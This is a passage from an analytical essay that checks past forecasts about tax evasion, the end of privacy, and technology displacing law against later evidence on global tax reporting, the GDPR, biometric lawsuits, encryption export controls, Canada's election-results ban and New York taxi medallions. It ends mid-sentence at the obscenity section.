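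The period he forecast did include a fiscal crisis. Average tax revenue fell by 1.4 points of GDP between 2007 and 2010, and several European governments nearly ran out of money. But a banking collapse and a recession caused the crisis, and the governments in trouble went on to collect more. Greece's tax revenue rose by 7.4 points of GDP between 2010 and 2024.

The largest fall in tax revenue as a share of GDP was in Ireland, from 30.8% in 2000 to 21.7% in 2024. The OECD attributes most of the drop since 2010 to an exceptional jump in Irish GDP in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved valuable patents and other assets there. Irish tax receipts, meanwhile, have grown strongly.

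Many countries outside the OECD already collected 20% of GDP or less in taxes when Rees-Mogg wrote. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*, tax revenue in low-income countries rose from around 10% of GDP in the early 1990s to about 13% in 2023.

The forecasters were also wrong about which taxes would lose revenue. Rees-Mogg expected governments to rely more on indirect taxes and property taxes, but neither has grown as a share of GDP since 2000. Personal income tax accounted for half of the 1.8-point rise in total taxes between 2011 and 2023, according to OECD (2025). Wages were its main source in all 29 countries with detailed figures. In most of them, the share from self-employment and investments had grown, although the forecast implied those incomes would vanish first.

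People also moved less than the Bermuda example suggests. Cristobal Young and colleagues (2016) followed Americans who earned a million dollars a year through 13 years of tax returns. About 2.4% of them moved to another state in a given year, compared with 2.9% of the whole population. Moving abroad helps an American even less, since the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. Some countries do compete for the rich much as Davidson and Rees-Mogg described. The two writers admired Switzerland for offering wealthy foreigners a fixed annual tax of about $45,000. In 2017 Italy began to offer new residents a fixed tax of €100,000 on their foreign income, and it has since raised the amount.

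### Companies and the minimum tax

The Economist's and Tanzi's forecasts did better on who pays tax than on total revenue. OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2026) puts the average corporate tax rate, across the countries it covers, at 28.0% in 2000 and 21.5% in 2019. Governments cut rates partly to attract companies that could go elsewhere. Contributions from wages grew over the same period, as The Economist had expected of taxes on people who do not move.

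Corporate tax revenue rose while rates fell, mainly because profits grew and many governments removed exemptions. Large multinationals, the most mobile taxpayers, paid 44.5% of corporate tax in 2023, up from 42.8% in 2017, according to data from 60 jurisdictions in the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026).

Multinationals do shift profits, however. A company can place its patents in a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use them, which moves profit there without moving any staff. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated that multinationals moved about $1 trillion of profit to tax havens in 2022, roughly 35% of what they earned outside their home countries. The OECD still finds that profits are out of line with where companies have staff and buildings, especially in investment hubs, though less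 so than at the peak. Since the mid-2010s, large groups have had to report their profits, taxes and staff numbers in each country to tax offices. By 2022, 106 jurisdictions required these reports, and officials use them to choose whom to audit, according to Accounting Times.

In 2021 more than 140 countries and territories agreed on a global minimum tax of 15% for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Its home country can collect the missing 10%, or €10 million, less an allowance for staff and buildings. If the home country does not, other countries where the group operates can. By 2024 more than 35 jurisdictions had adopted the tax or planned to, according to Regfollower (2024), which adds that anticipation of the tax may have helped to stop corporate tax rates falling. The average corporate tax rate was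 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026.

The United States signed the deal under President Biden, but Congress never adopted it, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that it had no force there. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. That June, the G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent, and the wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. American groups now face only American rules on their foreign profits, plus any minimum tax charged by the low-tax countries where they book those profits. Many of these countries, including Ireland and Switzerland, charge one because another government might otherwise collect the money. The agreement has survived, but its main rules do not apply to the companies that prompted much of the concern.

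Governments also found a way around the ruling on the Mexican radio station. France since 2019 and Britain since 2020 have taxed large internet companies at 2% or 3% of their revenue connected to local residents, such as revenue from advertisements shown to them, wherever the companies' computers are. American governments have repeatedly threatened tariffs in response, and Canada dropped its own version of the tax in 2025.

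### How governments rebuilt the reporting

In the 1990s, rich people could hide money in a Swiss bank without any encryption, because Swiss law made it a crime for bankers to reveal who their customers were. Davidson and Rees-Mogg thought technology would extend this kind of secrecy to everyone, but the secrecy nearly disappeared over the next twenty years.

The change began with informants inside the banks. In 2007 Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker, told American officials how the Swiss bank helped Americans evade tax. In 2009 UBS paid $780 million to settle the American charges and agreed to hand over details of more than 4,000 accounts. Employees of banks in Liechtenstein and Geneva also copied customer records, which reached several European governments. These disclosures were possible, and Bennett's prediction failed, because the banks had kept their customers' names.

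The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which Congress passed in 2010, requires foreign banks to report accounts that belong to Americans. If a bank refuses, the American government takes 30% of the interest and dividends the bank receives from the United States. Congress has no authority over a bank in Zurich, but few banks can do without American markets. Brazil later used the same kind of leverage on the social network X.

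Other governments wanted the same information, and in 2014 the OECD published a common standard for exchanging it. Under it, banks ask each customer where they live for tax purposes. Each year they send the balance and income of foreign customers' accounts to their own tax office, which passes the data to the tax office in the customer's home country. That office can check the data against the customer's tax return. The first exchanges took place in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part, including Switzerland and the Cayman Islands. In 2023 they exchanged data on 134 million accounts, worth nearly €12 trillion.

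The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that households kept wealth worth about a tenth of world GDP in tax havens in 2022, much as they had a decade earlier. But they hid only about a quarter of it from their tax offices, whereas they had once hidden most of it. On this estimate, hidden offshore wealth fell by about two thirds in less than ten years. The one-quarter figure is a central estimate with a wide range, because nobody can observe evasion directly.

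Elisa Casi and colleagues (2020) found that the new standard cut the deposits that foreigners held in tax havens by about 11.5%, but some of the money seems to have moved to the United States, which has not joined the standard and sends other countries less information than it demands from them. The standard also misses foreign houses and flats, because banks do not report them.

### Shops and online marketplaces

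Brand's forecast about sales taxes looked plausible for a long time. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not make a seller collect its sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or a warehouse. Customers were supposed to pay the tax themselves, but few did. Federal auditors estimated in 2017 that states could raise $8 billion to $13 billion more a year if they could make distant sellers collect the tax.

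In 2016 South Dakota passed a law to challenge the 1992 ruling. It applied to sellers with more than $100,000 in annual sales to the state, or at least 200 transactions. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018) the Supreme Court overruled its earlier decision by five votes to four. Every state with a general sales tax now taxes distant sellers, and states make marketplaces such as Amazon and Etsy collect the tax for the small traders who use them. The 26-year delay is good evidence that law lags behind technology. But the law did catch up, and Amazon had agreed to collect the tax in every state with a general sales tax a year before the 2018 ruling.

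Walter Wriston, a former head of the bank Citicorp, remarked in *The Twilight of Sovereignty* (1992) that a programmer could walk past any customs officer with a billion-dollar program and nothing of "value" to declare. He was right about customs duties, which members of the World Trade Organization agreed in 1998 not to charge on electronic transmissions. But the European Union still taxes such programs, and since 2003 it has required foreign sellers of digital services to charge value added tax at the rate of the customer's country.

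Karlin was right that the internet would cut out many travel agents, brokers and distributors. But it replaced them with a few very large firms, including Amazon, Airbnb, Uber and PayPal, which record every sale automatically. Those records make income easier to tax, as the records of industrial firms did. Since 2023 in the EU and 2024 in Britain, such platforms have had to report their sellers' earnings to the tax office, including those of drivers and landlords who once took cash.

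Voters can still limit this kind of reporting. In 2021 Congress ordered payment companies to report anyone who received more than $600 a year for goods and services. After complaints from casual sellers, the IRS postponed the rule three times, and in 2025 Congress restored the old threshold of $20,000 and 200 transactions.

### Cryptocurrency

Bitcoin, which began in 2009, is the closest thing to the money that Davidson and Rees-Mogg described. No government issues it, people can send it across borders without a bank, and forging it is practically impossible. Few other writers in 1997 came as close, but Davidson and Rees-Mogg got some details wrong. They expected private companies to issue digital money backed by gold, and they thought it would end inflation.

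Cryptocurrency has helped some people avoid tax. By late 2015 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, had millions of customers, but the IRS found that only 802 people had reported a gain or loss on bitcoin for that year. The IRS went to court, and in 2017 a judge ordered Coinbase to hand over data on about 14,000 customers with large transactions.

Tom Meling, Magne Mogstad and Arnstein Vestre (2024) matched trading records in Norway with tax returns and found that 88% of cryptocurrency holders had not declared their holdings. Many had not declared them even when their exchange shared data with the tax office. Most owed so little that a case against each would cost more than it recovered.

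This resembles the early years of file sharing, when nearly everyone who could break copyright law did. But the tax office has better evidence than record companies had, because Bitcoin's ledger is public and permanent. An investigator who links one address to a person can often follow that person's payments for years. Services such as Tornado Cash and currencies such as Monero hide the trail, but most people eventually want pounds or dollars, and they usually get them from an exchange that has their name on file. EU law will ban exchanges from handling currencies like Monero from July 2027.

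Governments are now extending bank-style reporting to crypto exchanges. Since January 2026, exchanges in Britain, the EU and several dozen other places have collected customer data under an OECD standard, and tax offices will begin sharing it with each other in 2027. American exchanges now report customers' sales to the tax service, beginning with those made in 2025. Programs that let people trade without an exchange are harder to cover. The US Treasury tried to make the firms behind them report too, but Congress cancelled that rule in April 2025, so someone who trades only through such programs can still avoid being reported.

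### Scores for the tax forecasts

The technical and behavioural premises were both partly right. Strong encryption is widespread and people can send money without a bank, but most payments now leave more records than cash did. Many people hid income when nobody reported it, but most kept working for employers and buying through large companies, and few of the rich moved away. Frezza, Rees-Mogg and Davidson were wrong that taxes would become uncollectable, and the dates in the column and the book were also wrong. Brand's forecast depended on nobody being able to track online payments, which never happened, so the consequences he predicted can't be tested.

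The Economist was right that company tax rates would fall and that wages would bear more of the tax burden. The "sizeable dent" it predicted in total revenue has not appeared, though it gave no date. The pressures Tanzi called "termites" lowered corporate tax rates and, for a time, weakened taxes on offshore wealth, but governments have partly reversed both effects.

Stephen Kobrin, a professor of management, made a conditional forecast that has held up better than most. In a 1997 *Foreign Policy* article, quoted in Kaza's review of *The Sovereign Individual* (1998), he said that governments would struggle to track money across borders without severe restrictions on privacy, and that such restrictions were "not out of the question". Governments did learn to track it, by collecting the details of more than a hundred million accounts a year without needing to suspect any of the owners.

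## Constant exposure: the forecast that privacy was finished

The bank reports that help governments collect income tax also show officials how much tens of millions of people have saved. Around 2000, many writers would have seen such a system as proof that privacy was over. In a December 1999 Detroit News column, quoted in a file for student debaters hosted by the University of Vermont, Laura Berman listed privacy among the casualties of the twentieth century, along with smallpox and the milkman.

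"Privacy is dead" can mean that companies and governments watch people almost all the time, that people no longer mind, or that privacy law cannot work. The first is a technical premise, the second a behavioural premise and the third a legal conclusion. Any of these can be true without the others. Someone who hates being filmed may live on a street full of cameras, and a law may still stop the police from searching the footage without a judge's permission.

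### Who forecast what

Scott McNealy, head of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave a short version of this forecast in January 1999 at the launch of Jini, a technology for connecting devices over a network. Asked about privacy, he called the issue a "red herring" and told reporters, "You have zero privacy anyway", and then, "Get over it." The next day, the security expert Bruce Schneier forwarded the news to the cypherpunks mailing list with the comment "Wow" (Schneier (1999), in *Sun and Privacy*).

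McNealy was describing 1999 and telling people how to feel about it, and he made no claim about the law. In a September 2000 speech in Australia, quoted in the blog post *Zero Privacy*, he explained that anyone hit by a truck would want the ambulance driver to be able to read their medical records online, even if some other driver might pry. This is a reasonable argument about one trade-off, but it is much weaker than the slogan. He later told a conference that companies needed "technology and rules" to protect personal data, or people would stay offline, according to LinuxSecurity's *Private identities become a corporate focus*.

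In his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, the novelist David Brin forecast constant observation. He wrote in the first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, that it was "already far too late to prevent the invasion of cameras and databases", however many laws legislatures passed. He imagined two cities, ten or twenty years ahead, with a camera on every lamp post. In one city, only the police see the pictures. In the other, anyone can call up any camera on a wristwatch, including the cameras inside police headquarters. He thought these were the only two options and urged readers to choose the second. He considered laws against collecting information futile, but he had great faith in laws that force the powerful to be open.

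Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, replied to both men in *The Death of Privacy?* (Froomkin, 2000). He defined informational privacy as the ability to control the acquisition or release of information about oneself. He listed the technologies that threatened it, from browser cookies to satellites, and agreed that nearly everyone might soon live in a goldfish bowl. But he thought it was premature to give up on the law. Although police officers and private snoops sometimes break wiretapping laws, there would be much more eavesdropping if it were legal and every hobby shop sold the equipment.

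Froomkin added that a privacy rule works only if somebody has an incentive to police it. Defendants have a strong incentive to challenge an illegal wiretap because judges throw out the evidence, whereas nobody involved in a drug sale has a reason to report it. He concluded that a legal response "must come soon, or it will indeed be too late", a conditional forecast without a date.

On 8 January 2010, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in an interview at an awards ceremony in San Francisco that people had become comfortable sharing more information with more people, and that this social norm had "evolved over time" (Prince (2010), in *Facebook CEO*). He said that Facebook's role was to keep up with the norm. About a month earlier, Facebook had made users' status updates visible to the whole web by default, according to Dark Reading's *Facebook CEO*. Duck of Minerva's *We Decided That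 These Would Be the Social Norms Now* (2010) took its title from a less careful sentence in the same interview. If a company decides the norm, its users' later behaviour is poor evidence that the norm changed by itself.

### How much of life is recorded

Steven Englehardt and Arvind Narayanan (2016) sent an automated browser to the million most popular websites and recorded which outside companies each site contacted. Google's software was on about 70% of them. Apple's and Mozilla's browsers now block the cookies that let one company follow a person across many sites. Google promised in 2020 that Chrome, the most popular browser, would do the same, but later dropped the plan.

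Data brokers are companies that buy personal information, combine it and sell it. The Federal Trade Commission studied nine of them in 2014 and found that one held about 3,000 pieces of information on nearly every American consumer. Most people have never dealt with these firms directly and couldn't name one.

Phones supply the most revealing data. In 2019 the New York Times obtained more than 50 billion location records that a company had gathered through ordinary apps on the phones of 12 million Americans. The records had no names, but reporters could identify people by looking at where a phone was at night and during the working day. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) had found that four points of time and place were enough to single out 95% of people in 15 months of records from 1.5 million mobile phone users, even though the records were accurate only to the hour and the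 nearest antenna.

Face recognition has removed much of the anonymity of people in photographs. The American company Clearview AI copied billions of pictures from websites and lets police forces search them for a face. Another service, PimEyes, offers a similar search to anyone with a credit card.

Brin was right that cameras would spread. He counted more than 300,000 in Britain in 1998, and by 2013 the security industry's trade association estimated that there were up to 5.9 million. But neither of his cities exists in Britain or America. Shops and householders own most of the cameras, and the police ask for recordings when they need them. Brin also cited a 68% fall in crime in Glasgow and an even steeper one in King's Lynn, but a review of forty years of studies by Eric Piza and colleagues (2019) found that cameras reduced crime by about 13%, with the clearest effect in car parks. The best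 evidence for his second city is that ordinary people now film the police. A teenager's phone video of George Floyd's death in 2020 helped convict the officer who killed him.

McNealy's "zero" was too pessimistic about the privacy of communications. In 1999 most email and web traffic crossed the internet unencrypted, so anyone along the route could read it. Browsers now load more than nine in ten pages over encrypted connections, and billions of people use messaging services whose owners cannot read the messages. Outsiders now know far more about where people go and what they buy, but they often find it harder to learn what people write to each other.

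### Whether people stopped minding

Research on Facebook's users supports only part of Zuckerberg's claim. Fred Stutzman, Ralph Gross and Alessandro Acquisti (2013) followed 5,076 people in the Carnegie Mellon University network on Facebook from 2005 to 2011. Throughout that period, these users shared more with their friends, and therefore with Facebook and its advertisers. But for the first four years they showed less and less to strangers. Public sharing rose again only after Facebook changed its settings, around the time of Zuckerberg's remarks.

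Facebook users soon became careful again. Ratan Dey, Zubin Jelveh and Keith Ross (2012) collected the public pages of 1.4 million users in New York City in March 2010 and June 2011. Between those dates, the share who hid their list of friends rose from 17% to 53%. Simpler settings and press coverage of the privacy row probably both contributed.

Surveys show no sign that people have stopped caring about privacy. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,100 American adults, about eight in ten worried about how companies used their data, and 72% wanted more regulation. Yet 56% said they frequently agreed to privacy policies without reading them. This gap between concern and behavior is at least as old as McNealy's remark. *Zero Privacy* cites a survey from the start of the century in which Jupiter, a market research firm, found that nearly 70% of American consumers were concerned about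 online privacy and more than 80% were willing to give out personal information for a small reward.

Some economists conclude that people's behaviour reflects their real preferences and that their stated worry means little, because they lose nothing by telling a pollster that privacy matters. Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker (2017) found some support for this view when they offered MIT students a pizza for their friends' email addresses. Most students gave them the addresses, including many who had said they cared about privacy.

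Froomkin had a different explanation, which he called privacy myopia. A shopper who gives a store one purchase record thinks about what that record is worth alone, which is almost nothing. A data buyer wants it because it adds to a profile made of thousands of records. A sensible person can therefore agree to each small trade and end up with an overall arrangement they would have refused.

Experiments also show that how much people seem to value privacy depends on how the choice is presented. Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein (2013) gave shoppers in a mall gift cards and then offered to swap them. Some shoppers started with a $10 card that left no record of their purchases, and others with a $12 card that recorded them. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52% kept it, but only 10% of those who started with the tracked card gave up $2 to switch. Both groups were choosing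 between the same two cards, so neither percentage shows how much shoppers truly value privacy.

Resignation explains part of the gap too. In Pew's survey, 61% doubted that anything they did would make much difference to their privacy. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor (2008) estimated that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every new website they visited. People often refuse tracking when it is easy to do so. Since 2021, Apple has made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, with equally sized buttons for allowing and refusing, and by most counts fewer than half of users agree.

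Facebook also gave up its theory. Campaign groups had complained to the FTC in December 2009 about the new settings, and in 2011 Facebook agreed to get users' consent before overriding their choices. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for breaking that agreement. That year Zuckerberg forecast that people would move towards private, encrypted services. His 2010 claim was partly self-defeating, because acting on it led to the 2011 agreement that restricted Facebook.

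### Laws that spread faster than the forecasters expected

Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, counted 172 countries with data privacy laws in early 2025, up from about 40 at the end of the 1990s. The United States still has no general federal law. Marc Rotenberg, an American campaigner, called for one in 1998, with a right of access to one's data, a way to enforce it and a federal privacy agency. Twenty years later, The Irish Times' *Data privacy* noted that the EU had since adopted roughly what he proposed. Congress debated broad bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed neither. By January 2026, 19 states had general privacy laws in force, or 20 counting Florida's narrower act.

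The most influential law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Under it, a company needs a legal ground to use anyone's personal data, such as consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest" that the person's interests do not outweigh. People can demand a copy of their data and can often have it deleted. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

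By January 2026 GDPR fines had reached about €7 billion, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Meta, Facebook's owner, received the largest, €1.2 billion, in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States without enough protection. Regulators have also used the GDPR against AI developers.

Enforcement is weaker than these sums suggest. A company with customers across Europe answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters, which for Google, Meta and TikTok is Ireland. Complaints take years to pass through one office, and because companies appeal, Ireland had collected less than 1% of its fines by 2025. The campaign group noyb calculated from official statistics that regulators across the EU imposed a fine in about 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023.

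Cookie banners are the clearest example of the weakness. EU law requires real consent to most tracking, which means that refusing must be as easy as agreeing. Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading banner systems and found that only 11.8% met the minimum legal requirements. In an experiment, they also found that removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised the rate of consent by about 22 percentage points. Firm enforcement does work, however. After the French regulator fined Google €150 million over its banners, Google gave Europeans a button to reject everything.

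### What the GDPR did to tracking and to firms

To measure tracking directly, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) loaded more than 27,000 leading websites as a European visitor would, before and after the GDPR took effect, and counted the outside technology companies each site used. The average number fell by 15% in the first week. Sites mostly dropped small suppliers and kept Google and Facebook, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. By the end of 2018 the average had returned to its earlier level, although a smaller effect lasted among advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely.

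One interpretation is that website operators feared the law and then learned that regulators were slow. The study ended too early to show the effect of the large fines from 2021 onwards.

Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps, they estimated that the law would reduce users' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

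Most apps have hardly any users, so the disappearances alone did little harm. The estimated loss comes mainly from the new apps that nobody released, since a few of them would have become popular. The study's main weakness is that it had no unaffected group of apps for comparison, because the Play Store sells worldwide. It relied largely on timing instead. Its estimate also left out the value of privacy. Still, the two studies together suggest that the GDPR changed the behavior of small companies more than that of the largest data collectors, which is nearly the opposite of what its supporters wanted.

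### Face recognition in court

Illinois passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and people wondered who would get the prints. The law requires companies to get written consent before collecting someone's fingerprint or face scan. People whose rights are violated can sue the company for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or deliberate.

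Facebook began suggesting names for the faces in users' photographs about two years later. Illinois users sued, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle. In November 2021 it shut the system down and deleted the face scans of more than a billion people. Meta has since brought face recognition back for limited uses, such as spotting ads that misuse celebrities' faces. In this case the law came before the product, contrary to the idea that law always lags behind technology.

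Texas has had a law similar to Illinois's since the 2000s, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and none did until 2022. Meta then paid Texas $1.4 billion, and Google paid nearly as much. The technology was the same in both states, but in Illinois the people affected and their lawyers had a reason to sue. This strongly supports Froomkin's point about incentives.

Such incentives can also be too strong. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the restaurant chain White Castle had broken the law each time an employee scanned a finger. The company estimated that this could cost it $17 billion. The following year, the legislature limited damages to one award per person.

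Clearview is the harder case. In 2022 it settled an Illinois lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States, but it still sells to the police. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it about €90 million in total. Clearview has no office in Europe and hasn't paid. Johnson and Post described this difficulty in 1996.

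### Police and location records

Froomkin did not expect the American constitution to lead to a great expansion in privacy rights, but in 2018 the Supreme Court went further than he had expected. Investigators of a series of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, 127 days of phone company records that placed one suspect's phone at 12,898 points. Earlier rulings held that people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a business. In *Carpenter v. United States*, named for the suspect, Timothy Carpenter, the court ruled five to four that this principle did not cover a week or more of location records, and that police generally need a warrant for them.

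The ruling has a large gap, because it limits only what the government can demand. Federal agencies have bought similar location data from brokers without a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. California has regulated the brokers instead, and since August 2026 they have had to delete the data of any Californian who asks through a single state website.

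### The European plan to loosen the rules

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. The Commission says it will save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). One change would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal merely because somebody could use it to identify a person. The package would also have let companies use more personal data to train AI systems without asking.

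The Commission did propose one change that privacy groups liked. People would set their choice about tracking once, for example in the browser, and websites would have to respect it and not ask again for at least six months.

The member states agreed on their position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. They kept the existing definition of personal data, as the EU's data protection authorities had urged (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). They also rejected the browser setting, which Germany and France had opposed as harmful to European business (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Their text would let websites use cookies without consent for more purposes, such as measuring their audience, and allow AI training on personal data under the "legitimate interest" ground, with a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted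 against the text.

Nothing in the data part of the package is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can't start until then. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and cookies, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). The digital rights network EDRi wants Parliament to reject the whole package (*The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). California already makes companies honour a browser signal that refuses the sale of personal data, and from January 2027 it will require every browser to offer that signal.

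### Scores for the privacy forecasts

McNealy and Brin were partly right that people are under constant observation. Companies record most purchases and movements, and Brin's forecast of 2008 to 2018 was about right for cameras and phones, but private messages have become harder to read. Zuckerberg was wrong that people had stopped caring about privacy. They share much more than they did in 2004, but they hide what they share from strangers when the settings allow, and they tell pollsters that they want stricter rules.

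Brin's version of the claim that privacy law cannot work was wrong. As he predicted, no law has removed the cameras, but Illinois law led to the removal of a billion face scans from Facebook, and the Supreme Court restricted how police use phone records. Froomkin's conditional forecast has held up best, though "soon" is too vague to test. The GDPR took effect eighteen years after his article, when Google and Facebook had already built their businesses on personal data.

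Privacy law as a whole has adapted, since regulators and courts enforce it and large companies change their products in response. But the European rule on consent to online tracking has little practical force, because most websites in the best study broke it and few were penalized. If the Council's text becomes law, the EU will repeal part of that rule, and websites that now count their visitors without real consent will be able to do so legally.

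## Legal rules that technology did displace

Technology has ended some legal rules and left others on the books with little effect, though collections of old forecasts tend to miss these cases. Four well-documented examples are American export controls on strong encryption, Canada's ban on publishing early election results, New York's limit on taxis, and American obscenity law as it applied online. Because all four rules failed, they can suggest why rules fail but not how often.

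### Export controls on encryption

Until 1996 American law classed encryption products as munitions. Companies needed a licence to export products with keys longer than 40 bits, and the government usually refused, according to *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history written for a group that supports strong encryption. The government wanted American intelligence agencies to be able to keep reading foreign messages. Many companies could not afford to make two versions of a program, so Americans often got the weaker one too.

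People who published encryption programs made US export controls on encryption hard to defend. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. The Justice Department investigated him for three years and brought no charges. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked whether he could export a book on cryptography and a floppy disk of the code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but required a licence for the disk. Zimmermann's supporters used this distinction to export PGP's code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers.

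Lawsuits against the controls had mixed results. A judge dismissed Karn's claim in 1996, but Daniel Bernstein, who had sued as a student for the right to publish an encryption program, won in a federal appeals court in 1999. The commercial argument was that the controls were sending customers to foreign competitors. A George Washington University report in June 1999 counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. A majority of the House of Representatives, 258 members, sponsored a bill to lift the controls.

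The White House gave way on encryption exports in September 1999. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers in nearly every country. It also let programmers post their code online if they told the bureau where it was. The government kept its embargo on seven countries, still reviewed many products in advance, and still required licences for some sales to foreign governments.

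In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the National Research Council had forecast this outcome. It reasoned that export controls could slow the spread of products but not of knowledge, and that widespread private use of cryptography was "inevitable in the long run". Zimmermann told Congress the same year that stopping encryption was like trying to "legislate the tides and the weather".

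Zimmermann overstated the case, because the controls still kept most people on weak encryption when the government dropped them. In the late 1990s, 95% of encrypted web connections used 512-bit keys (Bernstein, cr.yp.to blog, 2024), and researchers publicly broke a key of that size in August 1999. Industry forecasts of large losses were also doubtful. The Economic Strategy Institute predicted in 1998 that the controls would cost the economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The controls ended too early to test that figure, but online business had grown quickly under them. Amazon's revenue, for example, rose from $15.75 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999.

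Some of the paperwork remains. Exporters of many encryption products still send the government a report classifying them, with a copy to an office at Fort Meade, home of the National Security Agency. They do this under *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742* from the BIS, as the export bureau is now called.

Governments have since tried to control encryption through the companies that provide it. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports a tribunal's finding that Britain had ordered Apple to keep the ability to read iCloud accounts. In February 2025, after receiving the order, Apple withdrew British users' access to a feature that kept encryption keys on their own devices. Britain can give such orders to a company that wants to sell phones there, although it cannot recall a published program such as PGP.

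### Election results in Canada

In 1938, when polls in Atlantic Canada closed four hours before those in British Columbia, Parliament made it illegal to broadcast results to places where people were still voting. A royal commission concluded in 1991 that communications technology had made the ban obsolete (Government of Canada, 2012), but Parliament kept it for another 23 years.

The ban survived its first challenge over online publication. Paul Bryan posted early results on a website during the 2000 election, and a British Columbia court struck down the law in 2003. An appeal court reversed that ruling in 2005, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban in 2007 but said Parliament was free to repeal it. When broadcasters challenged the ban again in 2011, Michael Geist gave evidence for them. He argued that a ban had seemed feasible in 2005, when people had email and instant messaging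 but no easy way to reach a mass audience, and that social media had since removed that limit (Geist (2012)).

In January 2012 the responsible minister, Tim Uppal, announced on Twitter that the government would repeal the ban. Reuters (2012) reported that officials had by then given up monitoring early results. The Government of Canada's *Fair Elections Act* (2014) repealed the ban, and the 2015 election was the first without it.

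There is little evidence that Canadians were ignoring the ban. The chief electoral officer, Marc Mayrand, asked Parliament to scrap it in 2011 but acknowledged that he had no information showing widespread disregard at that year's election (HuffPost (2012)). The ban had also lost much of its purpose before social media gave Parliament a reason to drop it, because Parliament had staggered voting hours in 1996 so that late voters could learn results from fewer than a tenth of districts.

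In a 2018 debate recorded on openparliament.ca, a member of Parliament asked the government why it had not restored the ban, and said that people who emptied the ballot boxes had seen a shift in the last half hour of voting. This evidence is anecdotal, and the shift could have had other causes.

### New York's taxi medallions

A medallion is a metal plate that allows one New York taxi to pick up passengers who hail it in the street. The city has limited the number since 1937, and owners can sell their medallions, so the price shows what the right is worth. There seems to have been no well-known forecast that taxi licensing would collapse, and the city was forecasting the opposite, having advertised medallions as a better investment than the stock market. At a 2013 auction, a pair for wheelchair-accessible taxis sold for $2.5 million, up from about $1.3 million in 2008, and the city planned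 to sell some 2,000 more, according to ABC11's *2 New York City taxi medallions fetch $2.5 million at auction*.

By October 2014 the average price of an individual New York taxi medallion was $872,000, 17% below its spring 2013 peak (The New York Times, *As Uber Continues To See Rapid Growth, Taxi Medallion Price Plummets* (2014)). That implies a peak of about $1.05 million. The city had been publishing figures that showed flat prices, and took them down after the newspaper asked about them. The average was $79,106 in May 2021, more than 90% below the peak, according to city sales data in Daus's *In Depth with Daus*. Prices had recovered only to $115,000 by October 2025 (AutoMarketplace, *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%* (2025)).

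Ride-hailing apps got around New York's taxi medallion rule without breaking it. The city also licensed car services, which had to arrange each trip in advance but faced no limit on their number of cars. Uber, which began operating in the city in 2011, registered its cars in that category. Passengers could then use the app to arrange a ride while standing at the kerb. Lenders who had financed medallions sued the city, but in 2015 a judge ruled that a request through an app was not a street hail.

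Uber was only one cause of the fall. Lenders had encouraged drivers to borrow far more than a taxi could earn, which inflated the peak, and the pandemic cut demand for rides just before the 2021 low.

The city later extended its rules to app cars. In 2018 it stopped issuing most new licences for them, and in 2019 it set minimum pay for their drivers. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026) has raised the rates eight times since, and the drivers' median gross earnings run from roughly $1,100 to $1,400 a week. Yellow taxis still need medallions, but regulation has not restored the scarcity that made a medallion worth a million dollars.

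### Obscenity online

American obscenity law forbids distributing some sexual material even to adults. Under *Miller v. California*, a 1973 Supreme Court decision, a work is obscene if it meets all three parts of a test:

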